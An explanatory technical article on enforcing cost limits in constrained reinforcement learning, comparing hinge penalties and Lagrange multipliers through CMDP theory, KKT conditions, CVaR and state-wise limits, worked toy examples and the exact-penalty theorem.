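# Hinge Penalties and Lagrange Multipliers for Enforcing Limits in Reinforcement Learning

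## What constrained reinforcement learning asks for

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards behaviour that scored well. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second quantity that has to stay under a limit, such as the number of collisions a robot has, or the number of tokens (word fragments) or harmful answers a chatbot produces. Two widely used methods for enforcing the limit start from the same formal problem. A hinge penalty subtracts an amount from the score that is zero up to the limit and grows beyond it. The Lagrange multiplier method subtracts the limited quantity multiplied by a weight, and adjusts that weight during training.

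*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments built at OpenAI. One of its tasks shows the parts of that problem. A small robot, with one motor for turning and one for driving, has to reach a goal on a floor scattered with hazards, which are circles it can drive through but should not. When it reaches the goal, a new one appears elsewhere. Each episode, or run of the task, lasts 1,000 time steps, and the layout changes every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a path.

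The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, by which the robot picks an action from its sensor readings. The *reward* is a number at each step, higher when the robot gets closer to the goal. The *cost* is a separate number, 1 on every step the robot spends in a hazard and 0 otherwise. The *limit*, written d, is the largest average cost the designer accepts. Ray and colleagues set it at 25 per episode, so the robot may spend 2.5% of its time in hazards. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on reward alone in their successor to this task. Its cost was about 48 per episode, 1.93 times the limit, because the quick way to the goal often leads through a hazard.

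### The formal problem

The standard way to write this down is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of the states the system can be in, the actions open to it, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward r, a cost c and the limit d. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later steps count for less. A policy π then has an expected total reward and an expected total cost:

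R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]  and  C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cₜ ]

The task is to maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d. The *excess* g(π) = C(π) − d is positive when the cost exceeds the limit. A policy is *feasible* if its excess is zero or negative. With several costs, each has its own limit, and a feasible policy stays within all of them.

The meaning of the limit d depends on γ. Ray and colleagues use plain sums (γ = 1), so their limit of 25 is a count of unsafe steps. With γ = 0.99, a robot that never left the hazards would accumulate a discounted cost of only about 100, so a limit of 25 would be far looser than it looks.

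The limit also applies to an average. A robot with no unsafe steps in half its episodes and 50 in the other half exactly meets a limit of 25. *Lecture 10* of a university course on reinforcement learning (Poupart, 2025) lists stricter versions, including a limit on every step and a cap on the probability of exceeding the limit. Most algorithms and benchmarks use the average.

### Why designers state a limit

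The obvious alternative to a limit is to train on reward minus w times cost, where w is a fixed weight, and leave the algorithm unchanged. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the robot tasks, illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a limit, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car stays within that rate.

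The underlying difficulty is that nobody can compute the right weight from the desired cost before training. Ray and colleagues point out that too small a weight gives unsafe behaviour, while too large a weight may leave the system unable to learn anything. A weight that suits one version of a task can also fail on the next. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a newer benchmark, trained policies on a harder relative of the goal task with the weight at 1 throughout and a limit of 25. The policies ended with these costs:

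| Difficulty | Average cost per episode, weight 1 | Against the limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 10.2 | far below |
| Level 2 | 50.2 | twice the limit |
| Level 3 | 87.5 | three and a half times the limit |

On level 1, the fixed-weight policy stayed far below the limit, but it gave up reward for safety that the designer had not asked for. It earned a reward of 27.1, while a policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9.

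A designer can retune the weight for each level, and people do. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a walking reward from earlier work whose four weights were found by an extensive search. But every trial in such a search is a training run. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example from outside reinforcement learning, a classifier that had to have at least half of its connections removed. A bisection search over the weight needed seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of the target. They add that a limit is stated in the units of the quantity it limits, so other people can check it and notice when someone relaxes it. Lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

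Limits are not right for everything. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a weight may be the better choice for a soft preference, where more of one thing compensates for less of another. Ray and colleagues discuss a deeper objection, that a designer who can write a bad reward can also write a bad cost, in which case using a limit only moves the mistake from the reward to the cost. They reply that cost functions can be learned from human judgements, just as rewards can, and that a rule such as "do not strike a person" should carry over from one task to another better than a reward does. They offer the second claim as a conjecture, and it is plausible, but their experiments do not test it.

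The criticism of fixed weights applies to weights on the *whole* cost. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties that apply only to violations. The simplest of these is the hinge, max(0, g), named for its graph, in which a flat line and a sloping line meet at a corner like the two leaves of a door hinge. The word was already familiar in machine learning from the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which support vector machines (a kind of classifier) minimise; m measures how clearly the classifier puts an example on the correct side. Tomilin and colleagues use max(0, speed − limit) as a cost for moving too fast and call it a hinge. Poupart writes the same function as ReLU, its usual name in neural networks.

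The other solution is to adapt the penalty weights during training. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) divides penalty methods for walking robots into those that fix the weights in advance and those that adapt or learn them. The Lagrange multiplier belongs to the second group.

### How a policy learns

Whatever the charge for cost, something has to turn it into a change in the policy. The usual tool is the *policy gradient*. Let θ stand for the parameters of the policy network and Gₜ for the total reward from step t to the end of the episode. Then, for plain sums,

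∇R = E[ Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where aₜ is the action the policy took in state sₜ and ∇ means the direction of steepest increase in θ. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in parameters that makes this action more likely. The formula therefore pushes each action up in proportion to the reward that followed it. It needs no equations for how the world works, only recorded episodes. With costs in place of rewards, it gives the gradient of C from the same recordings.

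Gₜ alone is a noisy measure of how good an action was, because every action in a lucky episode gets credit, including the poor ones. Training programs therefore subtract V(sₜ), the total that a second network, the *critic*, predicts from that state. The difference, Aₜ = Gₜ − V(sₜ), estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that state. If the critic predicts 12 and the actual total is 15, the advantage is +3 and training makes the action more likely; a total of 10 would make it less likely. A *cost critic* predicts total cost in the same way, and a positive cost advantage means the action led to more cost than the policy's average.

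Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the algorithm behind many of the experiments in this field. It makes several passes over each batch of episodes, which is economical but risky, since the policy drifts away from the one that produced the data. PPO tracks the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probability and maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. Take ε = 0.2 and an action that had probability 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.12, so there is nothing to gain from pushing it further on this batch. If its advantage is negative, the push downwards ends at 0.08. The minimum leaves the clip out of play when an action has moved the wrong way, so the algorithm can still correct the error.

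### The multiplier as a price

In **SPEED**, a problem small enough to solve by hand, we can calculate how much extra reward comes from loosening a limit. A robot chooses a speed x of zero or more. Its reward is 10x − x², its cost is x, and the cost limit is 3.

Without the limit, the robot would choose x = 5, where the reward peaks at 25, but this speed exceeds the limit by 2. The reward increases with speed up to x = 5, so the best permitted speed is the limit itself, x = 3, which gives a reward of 30 − 9 = 21.

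Loosening the limit slightly, to 3.1, raises the best reward by 0.39, to 31 − 9.61 = 21.39. That is about 4 per unit of extra cost. The exact rate is the slope of the reward at the limit, 10 − 2x = 4. The *correct price*, λ*, is this rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is loosened. Economists call it a shadow price.

The price enters the problem through the *Lagrangian*,

L(x, λ) = R(x) − λ g(x),

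which is the reward minus the multiplier λ times the excess. Above the limit the second term is a charge. Below the limit g is negative and the term turns into a bonus, which a hinge never pays. At λ = 4 the Lagrangian of SPEED is 10x − x² − 4(x − 3), and its peak is at x = 3. A multiplier finds the 4 by adjustment during training, while a hinge penalty can reach x = 3 without knowing it, provided its weight is high enough.

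The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are four statements that relate the optimum to the Lagrange multiplier. They are named after William Karush, who stated them in a 1939 master's thesis, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker, who published them in 1951.

- **The gains balance:** ∇R(x*) = λ* ∇C(x*). At the optimum x*, a small step brings exactly as much reward as its cost is worth at the correct price. In SPEED, 10 − 2·3 = 4·1.
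- **The limit holds:** g(x*) ≤ 0.
- **The price is never negative:** λ* ≥ 0. Loosening a limit leaves every old option open, so it cannot make the best reward worse.
- **Slack is free:** λ* g(x*) = 0. Either the optimum sits exactly on the limit or the price is zero.

If the limit in SPEED were 6, the robot would still choose 5. Raising the limit to 7 would not increase its reward, so the Lagrange multiplier would be 0. Tomilin and colleagues encountered this case on the easiest level of two of their eight tasks, where even a policy trained on reward alone finished within the limit. Those levels are therefore a weak test of how well a method handles a limit.

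The reward lost to a limit also depends on how tight the limit is. In SPEED, the best reward is 16 at a limit of 2, 21 at 3 and 24 at 4, so tightening the limit from 3 to 2 loses 5, while loosening it from 3 to 4 gains 3. Tomilin and colleagues trained policies with a multiplier at limits of 15, 25 and 35, and also found that tightening the limit from 25 reduced reward much more than loosening it increased reward.

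For smooth problems, the KKT conditions hold at any optimum under mild assumptions. Meeting them proves that a point is optimal only in well-behaved problems, such as those with a concave reward and a linear cost. These include SPEED but not neural network training.

### When the best policy is a mixture

In the Two Routes example, a delivery robot makes many trips and takes one of two routes each time. Route A has reward 0 and cost 0, and route B has reward 10 and cost 10. The average cost per trip may not exceed 4.

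Let p be the share of trips by route B. The average reward and average cost are both 10p, so the limit of 4 requires p ≤ 0.4. Reward increases with p, so the optimum is p = 0.4, with an average reward of 4. If the limit rose to 5, the robot could take B half the time, for an average reward of 5. Raising the limit by one unit raises the best average reward by one unit, so the correct Lagrange multiplier is 1.

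The best policy has to choose randomly between A and B. Always taking A uses none of the allowance, and always taking B incurs two and a half times the permitted cost. Mixing the two is possible only because the limit applies to the average cost. A limit of 4 on every trip would rule out B, since each trip by B has a cost of 10.

With a penalty of w per unit of cost, a trip by B is worth 10 − 10w and a trip by A is worth 0. The best policy always takes B if w is below 1 and always takes A if w is above 1. At exactly 1 every mixture scores the same, so even a designer who knew the correct weight could not work out from it that B should be used for 40% of trips. That share comes from the last KKT condition, which requires the average cost to equal 4 because the weight is not zero.

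Ramirez and colleagues prove that in some problems no fixed weight finds the constrained optimum. Their example minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit between 0 and 1. If sin x is instead added to the objective with a weight below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, which breaks the limit. With a weight above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, which uses none of the allowance. At exactly 1 these two points tie, and both give a lower penalised objective than the true optimum, where sin x equals the limit.

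## Choosing what to limit and where the hinge goes

An instruction such as "do not use more than 3 units of energy" can apply to every run of a robot, or only to the average over all runs, in which case some runs may use more (Gaurav, Rezaee et al., *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, 2022). A designer can also limit the energy used in each step, the probability of a breach, or the energy used in the worst few per cent of runs. These limits lead to different policies, so the designer has to choose one before deciding how to enforce it.

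### Limits on a whole episode

From here on, C is the total cost of a single episode. It varies from one episode to the next, and its average E[C] is the C(π) of the formal problem. The usual limit is on that average:

E[C] ≤ d

A limit on average cost per episode suits quantities where a low total in one episode makes up for a high total in another. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives total energy consumption as an example. Such a limit suits harm less well, because safe episodes offset dangerous ones, as a chatbot's harmless answers can offset its harmful ones. By the arithmetic in *BCPPO* (2026), the Safety Gym robot could spend half of one episode in twenty inside the hazards, at a cost of 500, and still meet its limit of 25 if the other nineteen episodes had no cost.

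A limit on every episode rules this out:

C ≤ d in every episode

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty. Charge left over from other trips doesn't help a driver whose battery runs out on this one. *SAUTE RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of landing a plane, where a 99% success rate may not be good enough.

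When outcomes are partly random, a designer can rarely bring the chance of a breach down to zero. The alternative is to cap it:

P(C > d) ≤ δ

Limiting the probability of a breach suits all-or-nothing failures, such as a spoiled batch in a chemical plant. It ignores the size of the breach, so with a limit of 25, costs of 26 and 1,000 count the same.

If size matters as well, the designer can limit the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes:

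CVaR_α(C) ≤ d

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100.

In the Two Routes example, where route B has reward 10 and cost 10 and route A has neither, the same number 4 gives four different optimal policies:

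| What the limit applies to | Formula | Share of trips by B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | E[C] ≤ 4 | 40% | 4 |
| Probability of a breach | P(C > 4) ≤ 0.1 | 10% | 1 |
| Worst 10% of trips | CVaR₀.₁(C) ≤ 4 | 4% | 0.4 |
| Every trip | C ≤ 4 | 0% | 0 |

The 4% comes from the average cost of the worst tenth of trips. At that share, the worst tenth contains all the trips by B, and trips by A make up the rest, so its average cost is 10 × 0.04/0.1 = 4.

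### The hinge of an average and the average of a hinge

A hinge penalty can follow the average cost or the cost of each episode:

κ max(0, E[C] − d)  or  κ E[max(0, C − d)]

The two penalties define different problems, although in code they differ only in whether the program averages the episode costs before or after it applies the hinge. Because the hinge is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of the hinge is at least as large as the hinge of the average. If 40% of trips go by B, the average cost equals the limit of 4, so the hinge of the average is 0. But each trip by B exceeds the limit by 6, so the average of the hinge is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4.

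Let p again be the share of trips by B. With the hinge on the average, the penalised score is

10p − κ max(0, 10p − 4).

The penalty is zero up to p = 0.4, so the score rises with p. Beyond that point, each extra unit of reward brings a unit of excess cost, which the penalty multiplies by κ. If κ is above 1, the score falls, so the best policy is the constrained optimum, which takes B 40% of the time. At κ = 2, for example, the score is 4 at p = 0.4 and −2 at p = 1. No fixed weight on the whole cost could single out the constrained optimum.

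With the hinge on each episode, a trip by B is worth 10 − 6κ and a trip by A is worth 0. The policy always takes B when κ is below 10/6 = 5/3 and always takes A when κ is above it. At 5/3, all mixtures tie, so no weight makes the 40% mixture the only best policy, just as with a fixed weight on the whole cost. Always taking A is right if the designer wanted every trip to stay within 4, and any weight above 5/3 produces that policy. But if the designer wanted an average of 4, this penalty gives the wrong policy at every weight.

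The hinge of the average also requires a good estimate of the average. A training program sees only a batch of episodes, and chance pushes some batches above the limit even when the policy's true average is exactly at the limit, as it is with 40% of trips by B. In that case, the hinge computed on a batch is on average about 0.06 for batches of 1,000 trips, 0.60 for batches of ten, and 2.4 for batches of one. With only one trip per batch, the hinge applies to each trip separately, so the penalty is the same as the average of the hinge.

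Jiang and colleagues work out which limit the per-episode hinge does enforce. For any weight κ, they prove, there is a number β such that the policy that is best under the penalty is also the best policy subject to

E[max(0, C − d)] ≤ β,

and β shrinks towards zero as κ grows. The penalty therefore limits the *expected excess*. (Jiang and colleagues call this a CVaR limit, but it does not single out a fixed share of worst episodes.) They prove a similar result for a flat charge on every episode that breaks the limit, which corresponds to a limit on the probability of a breach. Neither result promises a weight for every β. In Two Routes, weights below 5/3 give an expected excess of 6 and weights above it give 0, with nothing in between except at the tie.

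When a task has many steps, the program has to divide the penalty among them. Jiang and colleagues apply no penalty until the running total of costs passes d. They then penalize the step that crosses the limit for the excess over d, and each later step for its full cost. With a limit of 25 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, the first 25 unsafe steps carry no penalty, and each later one has κ subtracted from its reward. The same kind of hinge can enforce a token limit on each of a language model's answers.

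Under this scheme, the best action depends on the running total so far. A shortcut through a hazard may be worthwhile at a total of 5 but a mistake at 25. A policy that receives only the robot's sensor readings can't distinguish these cases, so Jiang and colleagues add the running total to its inputs. Sootla and colleagues instead add the remaining allowance, and replace the normal score with a large penalty once the allowance is gone. The limit is then the starting value of that input, and they found that a policy trained with one limit could also work with others.

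### Conditional value at risk

CVaR builds on *value at risk* (VaR), the cost at which the worst share α of episodes begins. At α = 0.1, no more than 10% of episodes cost more than the VaR. Keeping the VaR at or below d is the same as capping the probability of a breach at α, and it has the same weakness. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) notes that VaR does not measure the costs beyond it.

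Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, were looking for a way to reduce the risk of investment portfolios. Their method finds CVaR and VaR together, by writing CVaR with a hinge:

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + (1/α) E[max(0, C − ν)] }

Here ν is a trial threshold. The hinge measures how far each episode's cost lies above ν, and dividing by α turns an average over all episodes into an average over the worst share. The total is smallest when ν equals the VaR. A lower ν makes the hinge include more than the worst share of episodes, while raising ν past the VaR adds more to the first term than it removes from the second.

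With 4% of trips by B and α = 0.1, the expression for any ν between 0 and 10 is ν + 10 × 0.04 × (10 − ν) = 4 + 0.6ν. It is smallest at ν = 0, where it equals the CVaR of 4 in the table above. Costs in this example take only two values, so the worst tenth must include some but not all of the trips by A. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to such distributions, which are common in work with scenarios or finite samples. Many papers use α for the share of episodes *outside* the tail, so their 0.9 is 0.1 here.

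A policy meets the CVaR limit if, for some ν,

E[max(0, C − ν)] ≤ α(d − ν).

A CVaR limit is a limit on an average hinge, like the one Jiang and colleagues derived, except that the corner of the hinge is at ν instead of d, and training has to find ν along with the policy. A multiplier can enforce it like any other limit on an average. Meeting it also guarantees that at most a share α of episodes have a cost above d, so it is a cautious way to limit the probability of exceeding d.

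The disadvantage is that most of the data has little effect on the estimate. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the effective number of episodes as the tail share α times the total, so at α = 0.1, 100 episodes provide ten useful ones.

Tetteh and Fleming measured how large the tails are in practice. They trained policies with five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, each with an average limit of 25, and ran every final policy for 100 episodes. The CVaR of the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also broke the average limit, so the figures reflect poor enforcement as much as the choice of limit. However, one algorithm averaged 19 on the goal task, within the limit, and its CVaR was still 139.

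A stricter limit did not solve the problem there. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of methods, including multipliers driven by CVaR and policies that could see their remaining allowance. On the goal task, none of the 17 policies brought the CVaR to 25 or below, and reward fell towards zero as the penalties grew. On running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept the tail within the limit and still earned high reward. In single training runs, even an ordinary multiplier did so too when given a lower target for the average. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy can control the tail only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On one navigation task, just 7% of episodes were safe. Their evidence is a correlation across eight tasks, but designers can easily look for safe and rewarding episodes before imposing a tail limit.

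### Limits on each state or step

Even a limit on every episode lets cautious steps pay for reckless ones. A *state-wise* limit has to hold at each step separately:

h(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every t

where h measures how far a state is over the line, for instance the speed of a car minus the speed limit. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider such limits essential for driving and for robot arms. The name needs some care. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a "state" constraint for robots at disaster sites that caps the expected number of visits to unsafe states. That is a limit on average cost, like the one on hazards in Safety Gym.

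From some states, no policy can meet the limit. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that can brake at no more than 5 m/s². From 20 m/s it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so no policy can prevent a crash if an obstacle is 30 metres ahead. The paper therefore applies the limit to the predicted future cost from each starting state, and only where some policy could meet it. Limiting the average over starting states instead would let a policy crash from hard starts it could have survived, as long as it did well from easy ones. To enforce the limit, the method trains a network to output a separate multiplier for each state.

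Zhang and colleagues instead put a hinge on the prediction of a cost critic:

κ max(0, Q_c(s, a) − d)

Q_c(s, a) is the discounted cost the critic expects after action a in state s. The experiments used κ = 5 and a limit of 0.1 on tasks from robot control to driving. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe step that is certain to occur 100 steps later adds 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 to the prediction, so the penalty can take effect while there is still time to brake.

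Random disturbances cause another difficulty. If the cost of a step has no upper bound, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) argues, strict compliance at every step is impractical, and the limit can hold only with high probability. Small risks per step also add up. If each of 100 steps is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, only 37% of episodes are free of breaches. A designer who cares about whole episodes therefore needs a joint limit:

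P(h(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every t) ≥ 1 − δ

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, combined a joint limit with a hinge penalty to control a simulated bioreactor. In it, cyanobacteria produce phycocyanin, a pigment used in food and cosmetics. The policy sets the light and the inflow of nitrate. Nitrate has to stay below 800 and the product below 1.1% of the biomass, with 99% probability over the whole run. The penalty is a squared hinge on every step:

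κ Σₜ max(0, h(sₜ))²

The program adds the penalties for both limits. It applies the hinge, squares the result and then sums, so a step within the limits adds zero and cannot offset a breach.

Each h measures the excess as a fraction of the limit, so a nitrate level of 808, which is 1% over, gives h = 0.01. At the weight of 10 that Petsagkourakis and colleagues used, this breach reduces the reward by 10 × 0.01² = 0.001, while a 10% breach reduces it by 0.1. The final product concentration, which is the main part of the reward, was about 0.17. Small breaches barely reduce the reward, so this penalty alone cannot deliver 99% compliance.

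Petsagkourakis and colleagues close the gap by training against tighter limits. They replace h with h + b, where b is a safety margin known as a *back-off*. They first train with b = 0 and set initial margins from the spread of results over 500 simulated runs. Then they scale the margins by bisection, retraining each time, until a statistical lower bound on the share of fully compliant runs reaches 99%. The policy trained without margins broke the nitrate limit in the middle of the run and the product limit towards the end. Adding margins prevented both violations but lowered the final product concentration from 0.172 to 0.159, or about 8%.

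### Discounted and undiscounted limits

Lim and Yoo point out in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) that the limit and the measured cost must be on the same scale, because discounting makes a given limit looser.

Suppose a robot's cost of 25 is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, or 0.025 per step. Discounted at 0.99, the total is

0.025 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 2.5.

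A program that compares discounted costs with a limit of 25 therefore allows about 250 unsafe steps per episode instead of 25. The opposite mistake, comparing undiscounted costs with a limit of 2.5, makes the limit ten times too strict.

Ma and colleagues convert a per-step limit into a discounted one by dividing the permitted cost per step by 1 − γ. They allowed unsafe behaviour on 10% of steps, which with γ = 0.99 became a discounted limit of 0.1/0.01 = 10. In a 1,000-step episode, the same rate gives an undiscounted sum of 100.

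The rule assumes that costs arise evenly over the episode. The discounted cost of 25 unsafe steps is about 22 if they all come at the start and about 0.001 if they all come at the end. A policy that avoids unsafe steps early can therefore meet a discounted limit even if it takes many later, and no conversion factor corrects for that.

Fast simulators often run thousands of robots at once and update the policy after a short segment, before any episode has finished, so the limit can also be expressed per segment. If a segment lasts 50 steps, a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to 1.25 per segment. Lim and Yoo estimate the cost of a whole episode by starting groups of robots at different points in the episode, so that the segments together cover its full length, and adding up the groups' average costs.

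*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the undiscounted cost of an episode. It uses discounting only in the cost critic, which helps the policy learn which actions to avoid.

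## Shaping the hinge penalty and setting its weight

After choosing the limit, a designer still has to decide how the penalty should rise beyond it and how much weight the penalty should have. SPEED is a convenient test because each speed has a single cost, so the average, tail and single-step costs are the same. The robot's reward at speed x is 10x − x², and its speed may not exceed 3.

With a hinge penalty of weight κ on the excess, g = x − 3, the robot's score is

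10x − x² − κ max(0, x − 3)

At κ = 2, speeds of 3, 4 and 5 score 21, 22 and 21, so the robot chooses 4 and exceeds the limit by 1. At κ = 4, the same speeds score 21, 20 and 17, so the best choice is 3, exactly at the limit. It stays at 3 when κ is 6 or even 600, because the penalty at the limit is zero at any weight.

### Linear, squared and logarithmic penalties

The bioreactor controller in the previous section used a squared hinge, κ max(0, g)². Squaring smooths the hinge's corner. In SPEED, the best speed under a squared hinge is 3 + 2/(1 + κ), so it stays above 3 at every finite weight.

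A *logarithmic barrier* acts on speeds below the limit. It adds w log(3 − x) to the reward, where w is the weight. This term falls towards minus infinity as the speed approaches 3, so the robot keeps its speed below the limit.

| Penalty | Weight | Best speed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear hinge | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Linear hinge | 4 | 3 | 21 |
| Linear hinge | 6 | 3 | 21 |
| Squared hinge | 1 | 4 | 24 |
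| Squared hinge | 10 | 3.18 | 21.69 |
| Squared hinge | 100 | 3.02 | 21.08 |
| Logarithmic barrier | 1 | 2.78 | 20.05 |
| Logarithmic barrier | 0.1 | 2.98 | 20.90 |

The differences come from the slope of each penalty at the limit. At x = 3, reward rises by 4 per unit of speed. A squared hinge has a slope of 2κ times the excess, which is zero at the limit, so it barely penalizes a small excess. The robot speeds up until the two slopes match, which at weight 10 happens at 3.18, where both are 3.64. The barrier's slope, w/(3 − x), is already positive below the limit. At weight 1 it matches the reward's slope at 2.78, where both are 4.45.

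The slope of a linear hinge jumps from 0 to κ at the corner, so the robot can stay at the limit for any reward slope between those values. To set κ, the designer therefore needs only an upper bound on the correct Lagrange multiplier. A smooth penalty has a single slope at the limit, so it would hold the robot exactly there only if that slope equaled the multiplier.

Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, state the general requirement that the penalty be zero when there is no excess and positive when there is any, with a positive, finite slope just above zero excess. A linear hinge meets this requirement, as does the sum of a linear and a squared hinge, but a squared hinge alone does not.

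A fixed penalty for any excess fails too, because it jumps at the limit and stays flat above it. In SPEED, a penalty of 5 does make 3 the best speed, since 25 − 5 = 20 is less than 21. But a robot moving at 4 gets the same penalty at 3.9, so the penalty gives it no reason to slow down slightly.

### The exact-penalty theorem

A penalty is *exact* if some finite weight gives the true constrained optimum. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make this property the basis of P3O, an algorithm that puts the hinge inside PPO. Let π* be the best feasible policy and λ* the correct price. Their theorem states that if κ ≥ λ*, the policies that maximise

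R(π) − κ max(0, g(π))

are exactly the best feasible policies. With several limits, the penalty adds up the hinges, and κ must be at least as large as the largest price.

The proof starts from the penalised score of an arbitrary policy π and compares it with that of π*:

| Line | R(π) − κ max(0, g(π)) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ≤ R(π) − λ* max(0, g(π)) | κ is at least λ*, and the hinge is never negative |
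| 2 | ≤ R(π) − λ* g(π) | The hinge is never smaller than the excess, and λ* is never negative |
| 3 | ≤ R(π*) − λ* g(π*) | π* maximises the Lagrangian at the correct price |
| 4 | = R(π*) | Slack is free: λ* g(π*) = 0 |
| 5 | = R(π*) − κ max(0, g(π*)) | π* is feasible, so its hinge is zero |

For a speed of 4 in SPEED with κ = 6, the starting score is 18, lines 1 and 2 give 20, and the last three lines give 21. Therefore, no policy can score higher than π* under the penalty.

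The other half of the proof has to rule out unsafe policies that also reach the top score. If another policy with the top score is feasible, its penalty is zero and its reward equals that of π*, so it is also a best feasible policy. If it breaks the limit, Zhang and colleagues apply the same chain of inequalities and conclude that there is a contradiction.

But every inequality in the chain allows equality, so an unsafe policy could tie with π*. The contradiction requires a strict inequality. Line 1 is strict if κ is greater than λ*, because reducing the weight from κ to λ* then raises the score of any policy with a positive excess.

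Such a tie occurs in Two Routes, where the correct price is 1. A hinge of weight 1 on the average cost gives a score of 4 whenever route B's share of trips is 40% or more, so always taking B, at an average cost of 10, scores the same as the correct mixture, at an average cost of 4. At κ = 1.1, always taking B scores only 10 − 1.1 × 6 = 3.4. The weight must therefore be strictly larger than the correct price. SPEED has no tie at κ = 4 because its reward is a curve, which falls below the straight line of the penalty as soon as the robot exceeds the limit.

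Line 3 contains a more serious assumption. Zhang and colleagues justify it with the KKT conditions, but these concern only the slopes at π*. In a non-convex problem, a policy far from π* can have a higher Lagrangian than π* does.

The earlier example from Ramirez and colleagues, which minimises cos x while keeping sin x under a limit, shows the consequence. If the limit is 0.6, then sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8 at the optimum. The correct multiplier is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so by the theorem a hinge of weight 1 should be enough. With that weight, the penalised objective is 0.8 at the optimum but only 0 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 at x = π/2, where cos x is 0 and sin x is 1. Since lower is better, minimising it leads to a point that breaks the limit. The true optimum scores lower than this point only if the weight is above 0.8/0.4 = 2. The hinge is still an improvement on a fixed weight on the whole of sin x,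 which fails in this problem at every value.

Line 3 holds if the reward is concave and the cost convex. It also holds for a CMDP if the designer allows every randomised policy, since mixing two policies can produce any weighted average of their expected rewards and costs. A neural network can represent only some of these policies, so for a trained network the theorem can guide the choice of weight but is not a guarantee.

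### Exactness without convexity

The theory of exact penalties is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (Burke, 1991) traces it to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967, and describes it as an extension of the "big-M" method, which adds a large penalty to a linear program. *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions* (Zangwill, 1967) showed that in the concave case a single unconstrained maximisation can replace the constrained problem.

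Later work dropped the convexity assumption and proved a local result, that with a large enough finite weight, the constrained optimum is a local optimum of the penalized objective. Pietrzykowski proved this in 1969 for problems where the gradients of all the costs that have reached their limits are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Han and Mangasarian replaced this condition with a weaker one, that some small change would lower all of those costs at once, but they also required the optimum to be strictly better than every nearby feasible point.

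Under a further condition on curvature, Han and Mangasarian also show how large the weight must be, which depends on how the penalty combines the excesses over several limits. Suppose two limits have Lagrange multipliers of 3 and 4. If the penalty adds the two excesses, the weight must be above 4, the larger multiplier. If it penalizes only the larger excess, the weight must be above 3 + 4 = 7. If it uses the square root of the sum of their squares, the weight must be above √(3² + 4²) = 5.

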